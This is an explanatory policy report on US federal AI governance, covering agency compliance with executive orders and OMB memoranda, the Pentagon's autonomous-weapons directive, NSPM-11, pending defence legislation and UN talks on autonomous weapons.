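GAO then audited 13 of these requirements and reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that agencies had fully implemented all of them. Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, told MeriTalk that the result was "a good news report" and that, unusually, GAO had no recommendations.

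This result is weaker than a perfect score suggests. GAO chose requirements that concerned managing AI and hiring specialists across government, were due by the end of March 2024 and had clear deliverables. They made up less than a tenth of Stanford's 150. Two of them only required officials to "consider" something, such as giving AI projects priority for funding. GAO also counted late work as complete. A framework for approving new technology for government cloud systems was due in January 2024, but the responsible agency finalised it on 27 June.

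Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, used public information up to 20 October 2024 to check a wider group of agencies against requirements in order 14110 and M-24-10. M-24-10 is the OMB memorandum that turned parts of the order into working rules. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer and publish either a compliance plan or a written statement that it did not use AI.

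Of 35 large agencies, 30 (86 percent) had published one of these documents, compared with the 12 percent of agencies that had published regulatory plans under order 13859. The figures cover different documents and different groups of agencies, and a statement that an agency used no AI was easy to write. But the difference is large enough that it probably reflects a real improvement, especially since the researchers measured the 86 percent only weeks after the deadline and the 12 percent about 18 months after the deadline for the regulatory plans.

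Of the 35 large agencies, 33 had publicly named a chief AI officer, but only 47 of the 231 small agencies, or about 20 percent, had done so. Some of the rest may have appointed an officer without announcing it.

The reported completion rate is higher for order 14110 partly because GAO could ask officials for internal documents, while Lawrence and colleagues could use only what agencies had published. If GAO had examined the 26 unconfirmed requirements, it would probably have found that agencies had completed some of them.

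But the Biden administration also managed the work better. It set up a White House AI council and a council of chief AI officers, and OMB told agencies to post their inventories at a standard web address. Timing also helped, because most of Biden's deadlines fell while he was still president. The regulatory plans under order 13859 were due four months after Trump left office, when agency heads answered to a president who had not asked for the plans.

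### What survived the revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 with Executive Order 14148. GAO noted in September 2025 that OMB had since issued two new memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The first, M-25-21, replaced M-24-10 in April 2025 but kept the chief AI officers, internal AI oversight boards, compliance plans and inventories.

The inventories had the strongest protection. Trump had created them himself in order 13960, which remained in force, and Congress had added a similar requirement to the defence authorisation act for 2023. Congress had also required OMB to issue guidance on AI, so Trump's officials could rewrite Biden's memorandum but could not leave agencies without one. The White House AI council depended on order 14110 alone, so it lost its legal basis when Trump revoked that order.

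### Safeguards for high-impact AI

Memorandum M-24-10, from Biden's budget office, set rules for two kinds of AI, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". Agencies had until 1 December 2024, seven weeks before Trump took office, to put minimum safeguards in place, obtain an extension or waiver, or stop using the AI.

M-25-21 combines the two kinds into one category, "high-impact AI". A use is high-impact when the system's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. For example, relying mainly on a model's score to refuse someone a disability benefit is high-impact, but using a model to draft routine emails for the same office is not. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including some in policing, medicine and critical infrastructure, although an agency's chief AI officer can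 decide in writing that a particular system does not qualify.

For each high-impact use, the agency must:

1. test the system before using it;
2. write an assessment of its likely effects;
3. monitor its performance and any harm it causes;
4. train the people who operate it;
5. keep suitable human oversight;
6. give people affected by a decision a way to appeal or seek a remedy;
7. consult users and the public.

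OMB dropped some of Biden's safeguards, including a specific duty to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination. It gave agencies a year, until 3 April 2026, to put the remaining safeguards in place. An agency that has not done so for an AI system must stop using that system.

Agencies can depart from the practices in two main cases. A chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to rights or safety, or would unacceptably obstruct critical work. The officer must keep a record of waivers and report them to OMB. Small, temporary pilot projects can go ahead without following all the practices if the officer certifies and tracks them.

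This arrangement gives each agency's chief AI officer a great deal of power to decide which systems are high-impact and which safeguards to waive. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues found that 89 percent of the chief AI officers whose names were public also had another senior job. For 29 percent, that job was chief information officer, who usually runs an agency's computer systems. These officials know the systems well but may have to judge projects their own offices want to launch. OMB can question their decisions, but someone refused a benefit cannot sue solely because the agency ignored the memorandum.

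Compliance plans from 2024 suggest that agencies find it easier to create committees than safeguards. Of 42 agencies with plans, 37 mentioned an internal body to oversee AI. Only 14 said they had set up safeguards and oversight for generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content), and nine explained how these worked.

A Brookings Institution study (2026), based on several years of inventories, federal employment records and interviews with agency technologists, found that the number of publicly reported AI uses had surged but implementation remained "highly uneven". An agency's inventory may grow because it is using more AI, reporting it more honestly, or both. A longer inventory does not show that anyone tested the systems. An agency can also avoid scrutiny by leaving a system out of its inventory, as Homeland Security did with facial recognition.

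### The deadlines of 2026

Trump's three directives of 2026 set new dates. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the dates in order 14409, the June order on AI and cybersecurity. The other dates are in NSPM-11, on AI in national security, and order 14434, on the name "Super Intelligence".

| Due | Task | Responsible | What is publicly known | Status |
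|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July | Issue binding cyber directives to civilian agencies | Homeland Security, through CISA | CISA issued Directive 26-04 on 10 June | Done early, at least in part |
| 2 July | Form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Treasury | The White House launched Gold Eagle on 14 July | Late, judged by its public launch |
| 2 July | Prioritise the defence of military and intelligence systems | Committee on National Security Systems; the Pentagon | The order names no product to check | Unknown |
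| 2 July | Look for grant money for AI that finds software flaws | OMB | The order does not require publication | Unknown |
| 1 August | Develop a benchmark and threshold for covered frontier models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The order makes the process secret | Classified |
| 1 August | Design the voluntary testing framework | The same agencies | An official said it was finished on time; it was still unpublished in mid-October | Reported done, unverified |
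| 1 August | Expand hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists | Federal personnel office | No confirmed result | Unknown |
| 3 September | Update the autonomous weapons directive; set rules for AI in national security systems; plan computing capacity | The Pentagon, OMB and others | Outcome not established | Unknown |
| 3 September | Issue an annex to NSPM-11 | Not named | The annex is secret | Classified |
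| 3 October | Seven tasks, including faster purchasing, staff training and standard test methods | The Pentagon, intelligence agencies and others | Outcome not established | Unknown |
| 28 November | Propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" | The president's science adviser | The order does not require publication | Unknown |

An agency may have met a deadline whose status is "unknown". Under NSPM-11, for example, officials send the test methods to two presidential advisers for review and publish them only "where appropriate", so they could meet the deadline without telling anyone outside the government.

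Directive 26-04 is the clearest success. CISA issued it only eight days after Trump signed order 14409, probably because it already had the legal power and had been working on the problem. The directive makes agencies rely less on fixed severity scores when deciding which software flaws to repair first. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* calls it the clearest enforceable measure for carrying out the order at civilian agencies.

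Calling the Gold Eagle clearinghouse "done" can overstate progress, because an agency can set up a clearinghouse and still struggle to get companies to use it. Gold Eagle launched 12 days after the deadline, a short delay for a project shared by three departments. But *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reported that the White House would not say which companies had joined. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* pointed out that the main legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats were due to expire on 30 September.

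An anonymous official's statement is still the only evidence outsiders have that the testing framework was finished on time. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the framework's details just before the briefing on 4 August, though some of them had commented on a draft. This is consistent with the official's account, because the White House could have finished the document on 1 August and shown it to the companies three days later.

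### What predicts compliance

No study has isolated the cause of good or bad compliance, but agencies seem to do better when they know that an instruction applies to them. The regulatory plans failed partly because nobody published a list of the agencies that had to write them. By contrast, M-24-10 required each covered agency to name an official responsible for AI. But naming an official is not enough. Order 14409 assigns its testing framework to three senior officials, and outsiders still cannot check what they produced.

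Deadlines help, but less than one might expect. Agencies completed more of the tasks in Trump's first-term orders when those tasks had a deadline and a specific product. But agencies missed every deadline in the AI in Government Act, which also called for specific products. Deadlines probably work best when the person who set them is still in office and paying attention. For example, agencies began dropping Anthropic's products within hours of Trump's post in February 2026, though it is much easier to stop using one product than to inspect hundreds of AI systems.

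Renaming AI is another easy task that anyone can check. By early November, Arnold & Porter had found that agencies were already changing their language, and NIST had posted a notice about the change. If presidents judge agencies by such visible changes, officials have an incentive to make them before doing the difficult work.

Money and staff are harder to obtain. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues found that 65 percent of agencies did not specifically request AI funding in their 2025 budgets. Those that did, apart from the Pentagon, asked for an average of $270,000 to run the chief AI officer's office, perhaps enough for one or two specialists. The Pentagon asked for $435 million for its equivalent office. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury likewise did not specifically request money in its 2027 budget for the clearinghouse in Trump's June order.

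Specialists are also scarce. Lawrence and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 2 percent of new machine-learning PhDs in 2020 went into government and 60 percent went into industry. They think a lack of skilled staff and committed leaders explains the poor results better than deliberate resistance does. Large agencies' better record fits this explanation, but the greater attention they get from OMB may also explain it.

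Some of the most direct evidence favours public reporting. Lawrence, Cui and Ho first released their findings in a Stanford white paper in December 2022, blaming a "leadership vacuum" and a lack of capacity. At least eight agencies that had posted no inventory, including the Treasury and the transport and education departments, then published one or explained that they had nothing to list. Some may have been about to do so anyway. But naming the agencies that had missed a deadline took little effort, and more compliance followed at those eight than the deadline itself had produced.

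Secrecy removes this kind of pressure from much of the 2026 programme. But officials could still announce that a secret document was finished, when it was finished and who approved it, without revealing its contents. For the testing framework, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) goes further and suggests publishing a simple threshold for review while keeping the tests secret. Export controls have long worked this way, with public limits on encryption strength and computer performance.

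## Which rules limit military and intelligence use

The president can order the military and intelligence agencies not to use AI in particular ways, but presidents have seldom done so. The main rule on weapons, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons but bans none. Biden's NSM-25 came with a list of banned uses, which Trump rescinded in June 2026. NSPM-11, which replaced NSM-25, directs agencies to adopt AI faster and to test it, but leaves most of the detail to documents that were due in September and that the public has not seen.

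### The directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's own rule, so it ranks below a presidential directive. The first version, from November 2012, was meant to reduce failures that could make a weapon attack something its operators did not intend, the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has chosen, like a homing missile fired at a particular aircraft.

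Weapons of both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats told other governments in 2018 that the word was flexible because no single level of judgment suits every weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the phrase in the 2023 revision without clarifying it.

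The phrase does not require a "human in the loop", which usually means a person who approves each attack. Suppose an officer sends a drone to patrol a stretch of sea for two hours and attack any warship of a certain class. She has decided where, when and what to attack, so the drone could meet the standard even though nobody approves the strike itself. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official who cited the directive as evidence that a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may be true in practice, but the directive does not require it.

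Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The directive limits weapons through the approvals it requires.

### Two reviews by senior officials

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

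The first review covers the weapon's design. Section 4 of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires the officials to verify that the weapon can finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will otherwise stop or request further instructions. They must also check that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, that there is a plan for realistic testing, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

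For a weapon to pass the second review, tests must have assessed it in realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to defeat it, and shown that technicians can quickly reprogram it if it doesn't work as intended. Operators need training and clear procedures for switching it off, and lawyers must have completed their review.

A weapon that fails either review cannot go ahead, which makes this one of the firmest rules in American AI policy. Designers must "minimize" the probability and consequences of failure, which the directive defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It gives no figure for acceptable levels, so the reviewers still have a lot of latitude.

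Software updates are harder to handle. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from what the officials approved. A contractor might retrain a drone's recognition model every month, and after a year the small changes could add up to a drone that behaves quite differently from the approved version. The directive would then require a new review, but that review would happen only if someone noticed the change. The armed service that owns the drone is responsible for submitting it for review, and can ask a Pentagon working group whether a new review is needed.

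### Exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, as long as a person supervises them and they target objects such as missiles, not people;
- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels under the same two conditions;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming a drone's radio.

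The directive does not apply to cyber operations, mines or unarmed vehicles. An AI agent that broke into an enemy's network and shut down a power station would therefore need no approval under it, though other rules on cyber operations would apply.

Software that recommends targets to an officer also falls largely outside the directive, because it does not select and attack targets by itself. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this gap by treating the "kill chain" as a weapon system in its own right. Here, the kill chain means the software that combines sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike.

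The 2026 war with Iran shows why the gap matters. Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. Many officers shared the work, but at that pace they had little time to question a recommendation. Early in the war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school, killing an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to NOTUS, they had labelled the school as a military facility because of reportedly outdated data. Neither report establishes that AI contributed to the mistake.

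The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a provision passed by Congress, requires the secretary to give notice of such waivers. Notice cannot stop a waiver, but it makes it harder to keep granting them in secret.

Exempt weapons still need a legal review. On 28 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Many of these weapons defend bases against objects, so the legal review may be the main check on them before use.

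The directive binds everyone in the Defense Department, from weapon designers to commanders in the field, but it binds manufacturers only through their contracts. It sets no fixed deadline, because the duty to conduct a review arises whenever a military service wants a new weapon. Superiors can discipline or dismiss someone who skips a review, but the directive gives outsiders no right to sue. The department's leaders can rewrite it without an order from the president or a vote in Congress.

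### The uses that Biden banned

NSM-25 covered AI across national security, including the intelligence agencies, which Directive 3000.09 mostly does not reach. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* applied mainly to the government, not to companies. Biden's officials put the detailed limits in a companion document, the Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security. Among other things, it barred agencies from using AI to:

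- remove human involvement from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons;
- profile or track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech;
- infer someone's emotional state without a lawful and justified reason;
- infer someone's religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone;
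- estimate civilian casualties before an attack, unless the system had undergone rigorous testing and trained staff oversaw it;
- make the final decision on someone's immigration status.

The framework also identified "high-impact" uses, a category like the one in the civilian rules, M-25-21, but extended to actions that could seriously endanger national security. One example was classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. The minimum practices for these uses resembled the civilian ones. Agencies also had to train operators not to trust the system too readily and have it evaluated by people who had not built it.

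Chief AI officers could waive these practices on much the same grounds as under M-25-21, but they could not waive the bans.

EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) approves of the framework's "concrete steps." The steps were concrete enough for an official to tell whether a proposed use was on the banned list. But some of the bans were narrow. One covered tracking people "solely" for their speech, so it did not apply if an agency tracked a protester both for her speeches and because it suspected her of trespassing.

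The framework also had little time to work. Agencies had 180 days to turn NSM-25 into guidance for their own staff, a deadline that fell three months after Biden left office. Only the president and agency heads could enforce the rules, and any later president could withdraw them.

### What NSPM-11 requires

Trump organised NSPM-11, in the text that the White House published, around four pillars:

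1. Adoption. Agencies must find missions where AI would help, remove unnecessary barriers and give staff the most advanced models without delay.
2. Adaptation. They must draw on commercial and open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and may build their own where security or the mission demands it.
3. Assurance. The AI they adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. This pillar also contains a demand that no supplier be able to switch off or alter a system, which followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.
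4. Accountability. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for keeping the use of AI within the law.

Under the third pillar, agencies "shall" put in place rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. The Pentagon, acting through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence had 120 days to submit standard methods for this work. Trump also asked for a plan that included an AI test range, if Congress funds it.

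These are commands, but NSPM-11 sets no threshold for passing and does not specify what an agency must do with a system that fails. The rule for civilian agencies is stricter: under M-25-21, they must stop using a high-impact system that lacks the required safeguards. NSPM-11's definition of controllability includes the ability to "take corrective action as needed", so a system that nobody could stop would clearly violate the policy. It is less clear whether a targeting model that was wrong one time in 20 would violate it.

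The surveillance clause bars agencies from using AI to "conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". This adds little to existing law, because officials can authorise much of the surveillance that is not already illegal. American agencies have, for example, bought phone location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. With AI, an agency could combine such data to reconstruct the daily movements of millions of people. The clause would not prevent this if government lawyers considered it lawful and a senior official authorised it.

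EPIC objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although the Constitution also protects noncitizens in the United States. A memorandum cannot take those rights away, and the same clause requires agencies to respect the Constitution generally. But in practice, officials who rely on the text for guidance may pay less attention to people it does not name.

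Trump also ordered the secretary of war to review Directive 3000.09 every year, and the heads of national security agencies to do the same with their own AI guidance. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date six months after officials write it, so even a yearly review may be too slow. Officials could use each review to remove limits as well as add them.

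### What lapsed and what stayed

In section 3(f), Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The phrase almost certainly covers Biden's framework, but Trump did not list the guidance he was rescinding. It is less clear whether he also cancelled the policies that individual agencies wrote under NSM-25. In section 3(e), he told agencies to update their existing policies to fit the new memorandum, which suggests that those policies could stay in use until agencies update them.

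| Subject | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear decisions | Keep people involved in critical actions | No mention | Lapsed |
| Surveillance and speech | No tracking solely for exercising rights | No "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance; no censorship of free speech | Replaced with vaguer terms |
| Emotions and biometrics | Specific bans | No mention | Lapsed |
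| Estimates of civilian casualties | Only with rigorous testing and trained oversight | General duty to test | Specific rule lapsed |
| High-impact uses, minimum practices and waivers | Set out in the framework | New policy due by 3 September | Unclear |
| Autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 applied | Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September | 2023 directive is still the public version |
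| Frontier models before release | Voluntary tests through what is now CAISI | No mention | CAISI still tests under its own agreements |
| Secret provisions | Classified annex | New classified annex due by 3 September | Unknown |

The policy on high-impact uses matters most. Trump told the Committee on National Security Systems and the budget director to include reporting requirements, but let them judge how much of M-25-21 to follow, and what they decided is not public. If they copied its safeguards, agencies would again have minimum practices for high-impact systems, but if they found little of it appropriate for military and intelligence work, nothing would replace Biden's practices.

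The nuclear rule may also survive for now in Biden's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which contained the same commitment, although a new administration can replace that document too. Military commanders have their own strong reasons not to let a computer start a nuclear war.

Older rules still apply whatever either president wrote about AI. Although they were not written for AI, an agency cannot avoid them by giving the work to a model. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon. The Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act limit spying inside the United States. Ronald Reagan's executive order 12333 of 1981, which later presidents have amended but kept, requires intelligence agencies to follow procedures approved by the attorney general when they collect information about "United States persons", a term that includes permanent residents.

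### The update that was due in September

Hegseth had until 3 September 2026 to update Directive 3000.09. In July, Just Security described the update as pending and recommended tighter definitions instead of a complete rewrite, because officials and journalists often confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons. Three months after the deadline, no new version was public, and the official text is still the one dated 25 January 2023.

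Hegseth could have issued a revision in secret, but that would break with past practice, because the Pentagon cleared the 2023 version for public release. The defence authorisation act for 2024 also requires the secretary to tell the defence committees in Congress about any change to the directive within 30 days, so some members should know about a secret revision. On the public evidence, the Pentagon has missed the deadline for the revision and the 2023 rules still apply.

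Trump gave only general instructions for the update. It must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must fit the four pillars, the first of which is to adopt AI faster. Hegseth could meet these instructions by adding tests for AI targeting software or by exempting more weapons from senior review. Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to ask Hegseth what he was considering and told NOTUS that Hegseth had not replied. Only Trump can penalise Hegseth for being late.

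### An "AI-first" force

On 9 January 2026, before the memorandum and the war with Iran, Hegseth issued an AI strategy. He wanted the Pentagon to become an "'AI-first' warfighting force across all components". He also told officials to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The strategy binds Pentagon staff and reaches companies through their contracts. Gaps in the law now matter more because, under this policy, suppliers must allow any use that no law forbids.

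The Pentagon's expectations for human control are also changing. In April its Joint Staff approved a new edition of the doctrine on choosing targets. The Pentagon had not published it, but Bloomberg reporters saw it. According to their article, carried by NDTV, the doctrine describes current practice as one in which a person initiates each action, and future systems as ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

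This passage is a forecast and does not authorize anything. Doctrine guides commanders, and a new autonomous weapon would still have to pass the reviews in Directive 3000.09 unless it was exempt. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". But the doctrine is good evidence that planners do not regard a human in the loop as a permanent requirement.

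In a report of 14 October, GAO examined how development teams treat the Pentagon's softer rules. It surveyed officials from ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way, including some that identify targets. Four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's six "responsible AI" tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

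Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. The tenets' status and staffing are more telling. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a 2021 memo and are "not a department instruction". The office that helps teach them could hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February, and GAO reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. The tenets have more force for autonomous weapons, because reviewers under Directive 3000.09 must check that a weapon is consistent with the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy.

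The workload is likely to grow. On 30 September Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. The target for initial operations is 1 October 2027, according to a 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). According to the memo, the Pentagon also plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Each armed service will set up a matching command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

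Trump can create the command under an existing statute if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but the Senate would have to confirm a four-star commander. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need new legislation. Support for the command in this year's defence bill looks weak, judging by the headline of Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. According to the memo, without legislation the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

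The plan would not exempt the new command from Directive 3000.09, which applies to every combatant commander. But the command's mission is to build drones quickly and in large numbers, so its leaders would have a strong interest in short reviews, wide exemptions and frequent waivers, while the officials who conduct the reviews have many other duties.

### Critics and defenders of the change

EPIC considers NSPM-11 a removal of guardrails. In its view, Trump pays "lip service" to civil liberties and gives agencies little idea of how to protect them, while most of the memorandum's provisions work against them. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) similarly, but more neutrally, describes a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. Gallego argues that taking people out of decisions to kill makes killing easier, and so makes it easier to start a war.

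The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to speed up adoption while ensuring that AI is robust, controllable and subject to clear accountability. The best argument for this approach is that responsibility has to rest with a person. A commander who misuses a weapon can lose their career or go to prison, while a list of banned uses may be out of date when it is needed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which usually favours stronger AI safeguards, also welcomed the memorandum's updated policies and its plans to recruit technical staff (Rocco, *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*).

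Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, takes a position between the two. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he argues that the memorandum responds to the government's dependence on models it did not build and cannot easily replace. The government therefore needs both fast access to those models and its own means of checking them. But he thinks Trump left open whether the developer, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful surveillance. He wants Congress to write the main limits into law and fund independent testing.

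Horowitz, who is also at the council, told NOTUS that he was less concerned about changes to Directive 3000.09 because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. He is probably right about many accidents, since no commander wants a drone that might attack friendly troops. The incentive is weaker when the people at risk are foreign civilians, and in surveillance it adds to the risk, because a more reliable system can track more people. Horowitz also thinks Congress could protect the human role in decisions to use force.

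EPIC is right that the specific bans are gone. The defenders could still be right that other rules have replaced them, but that depends on whether the secret annex and the new policy for national security systems contain real limits, and outsiders cannot read either document. Officials could help settle the matter by publishing the policy, as Biden's officials did with the framework.

### What the defence bill would put into law

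Congress already imposes some duties by statute. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to create a committee of senior officials on the risks of advanced AI and to develop a standard way of assessing the models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The version of the 2027 act that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June 2026 would go much further.

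The Senate text repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Liang reports that the text gives these phrases some practical content by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and end an attack. Weapons would need a fail-safe that restores manual control, and would have to record how they selected their targets. The bill would also require the senior reviews by law and set up a central record of failures and near misses.

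The bill would also prohibit three uses of AI. The armed forces could not use it to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, or to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgment. Nor could they use it to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The nuclear ban would restore by statute part of what lapsed with NSM-25. It would not stop the forces from using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to forbid in a separate bill.

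The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, and its provisions are not an attempt to stop their use. The provisions largely come from a bill by the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them into the main text.

The House committee's less detailed version would tell the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind but leave more decisions to officials. It addresses targeting software more directly and would require guidelines for AI that recommends or materially influences decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Those guidelines could cover software that Directive 3000.09 largely leaves out.

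A statute would bind the Pentagon more firmly than any rule it has now, because neither Hegseth nor Trump could revoke it. Congress could enforce it through hearings and by withholding money. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces. A president might object that the statute interfered with his command of them, but under Justice Jackson's test his power would be at its weakest if he defied it.

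The bill has two weaknesses. Its central term would still be "appropriate," and NOTUS notes that the text does not explain what human judgment would look like in practice. The bill would also require the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that weapons work as intended against an enemy that adapts, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

None of these provisions was law in early December. The leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a final text after Thanksgiving, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* reports that senators were pressing for changes to unrelated provisions on Israel on 5 December. Disputes over spending and the war with Iran also threaten the bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National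 Security Outlook* (2026).

If it fails, its sponsors will have to start again in the new Congress, which begins on 3 January 2027. They would be in a stronger position then, because Reed is next in line to chair the Senate committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Trump could still veto the result.

### The American position in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, and the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed five years of work towards a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Russia also resisted binding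 rules.

Internationally, the United States takes a position similar to the Pentagon's domestic policy, which relies on officials' judgment and bans no weapon. In 2023 the Biden administration launched a nonbinding political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which dozens of countries endorsed. American officials have long argued that the law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whether a person or a computer chooses the target.

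Opponents of a treaty also reasonably worry about cheating. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that needs a pilot's approval to fire may look identical to one that does not, and a software update could remove that requirement overnight. Supporters can answer that states have banned other weapons, including biological ones, even though compliance is hard to verify, and that a ban still gives governments grounds to condemn and punish violators.

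The experts' two years end in late 2028, around the time of the next presidential election. Even if they produce a binding treaty and the next president signs it, it would bind the United States only after two-thirds of the senators voting approved it and the president ratified it.
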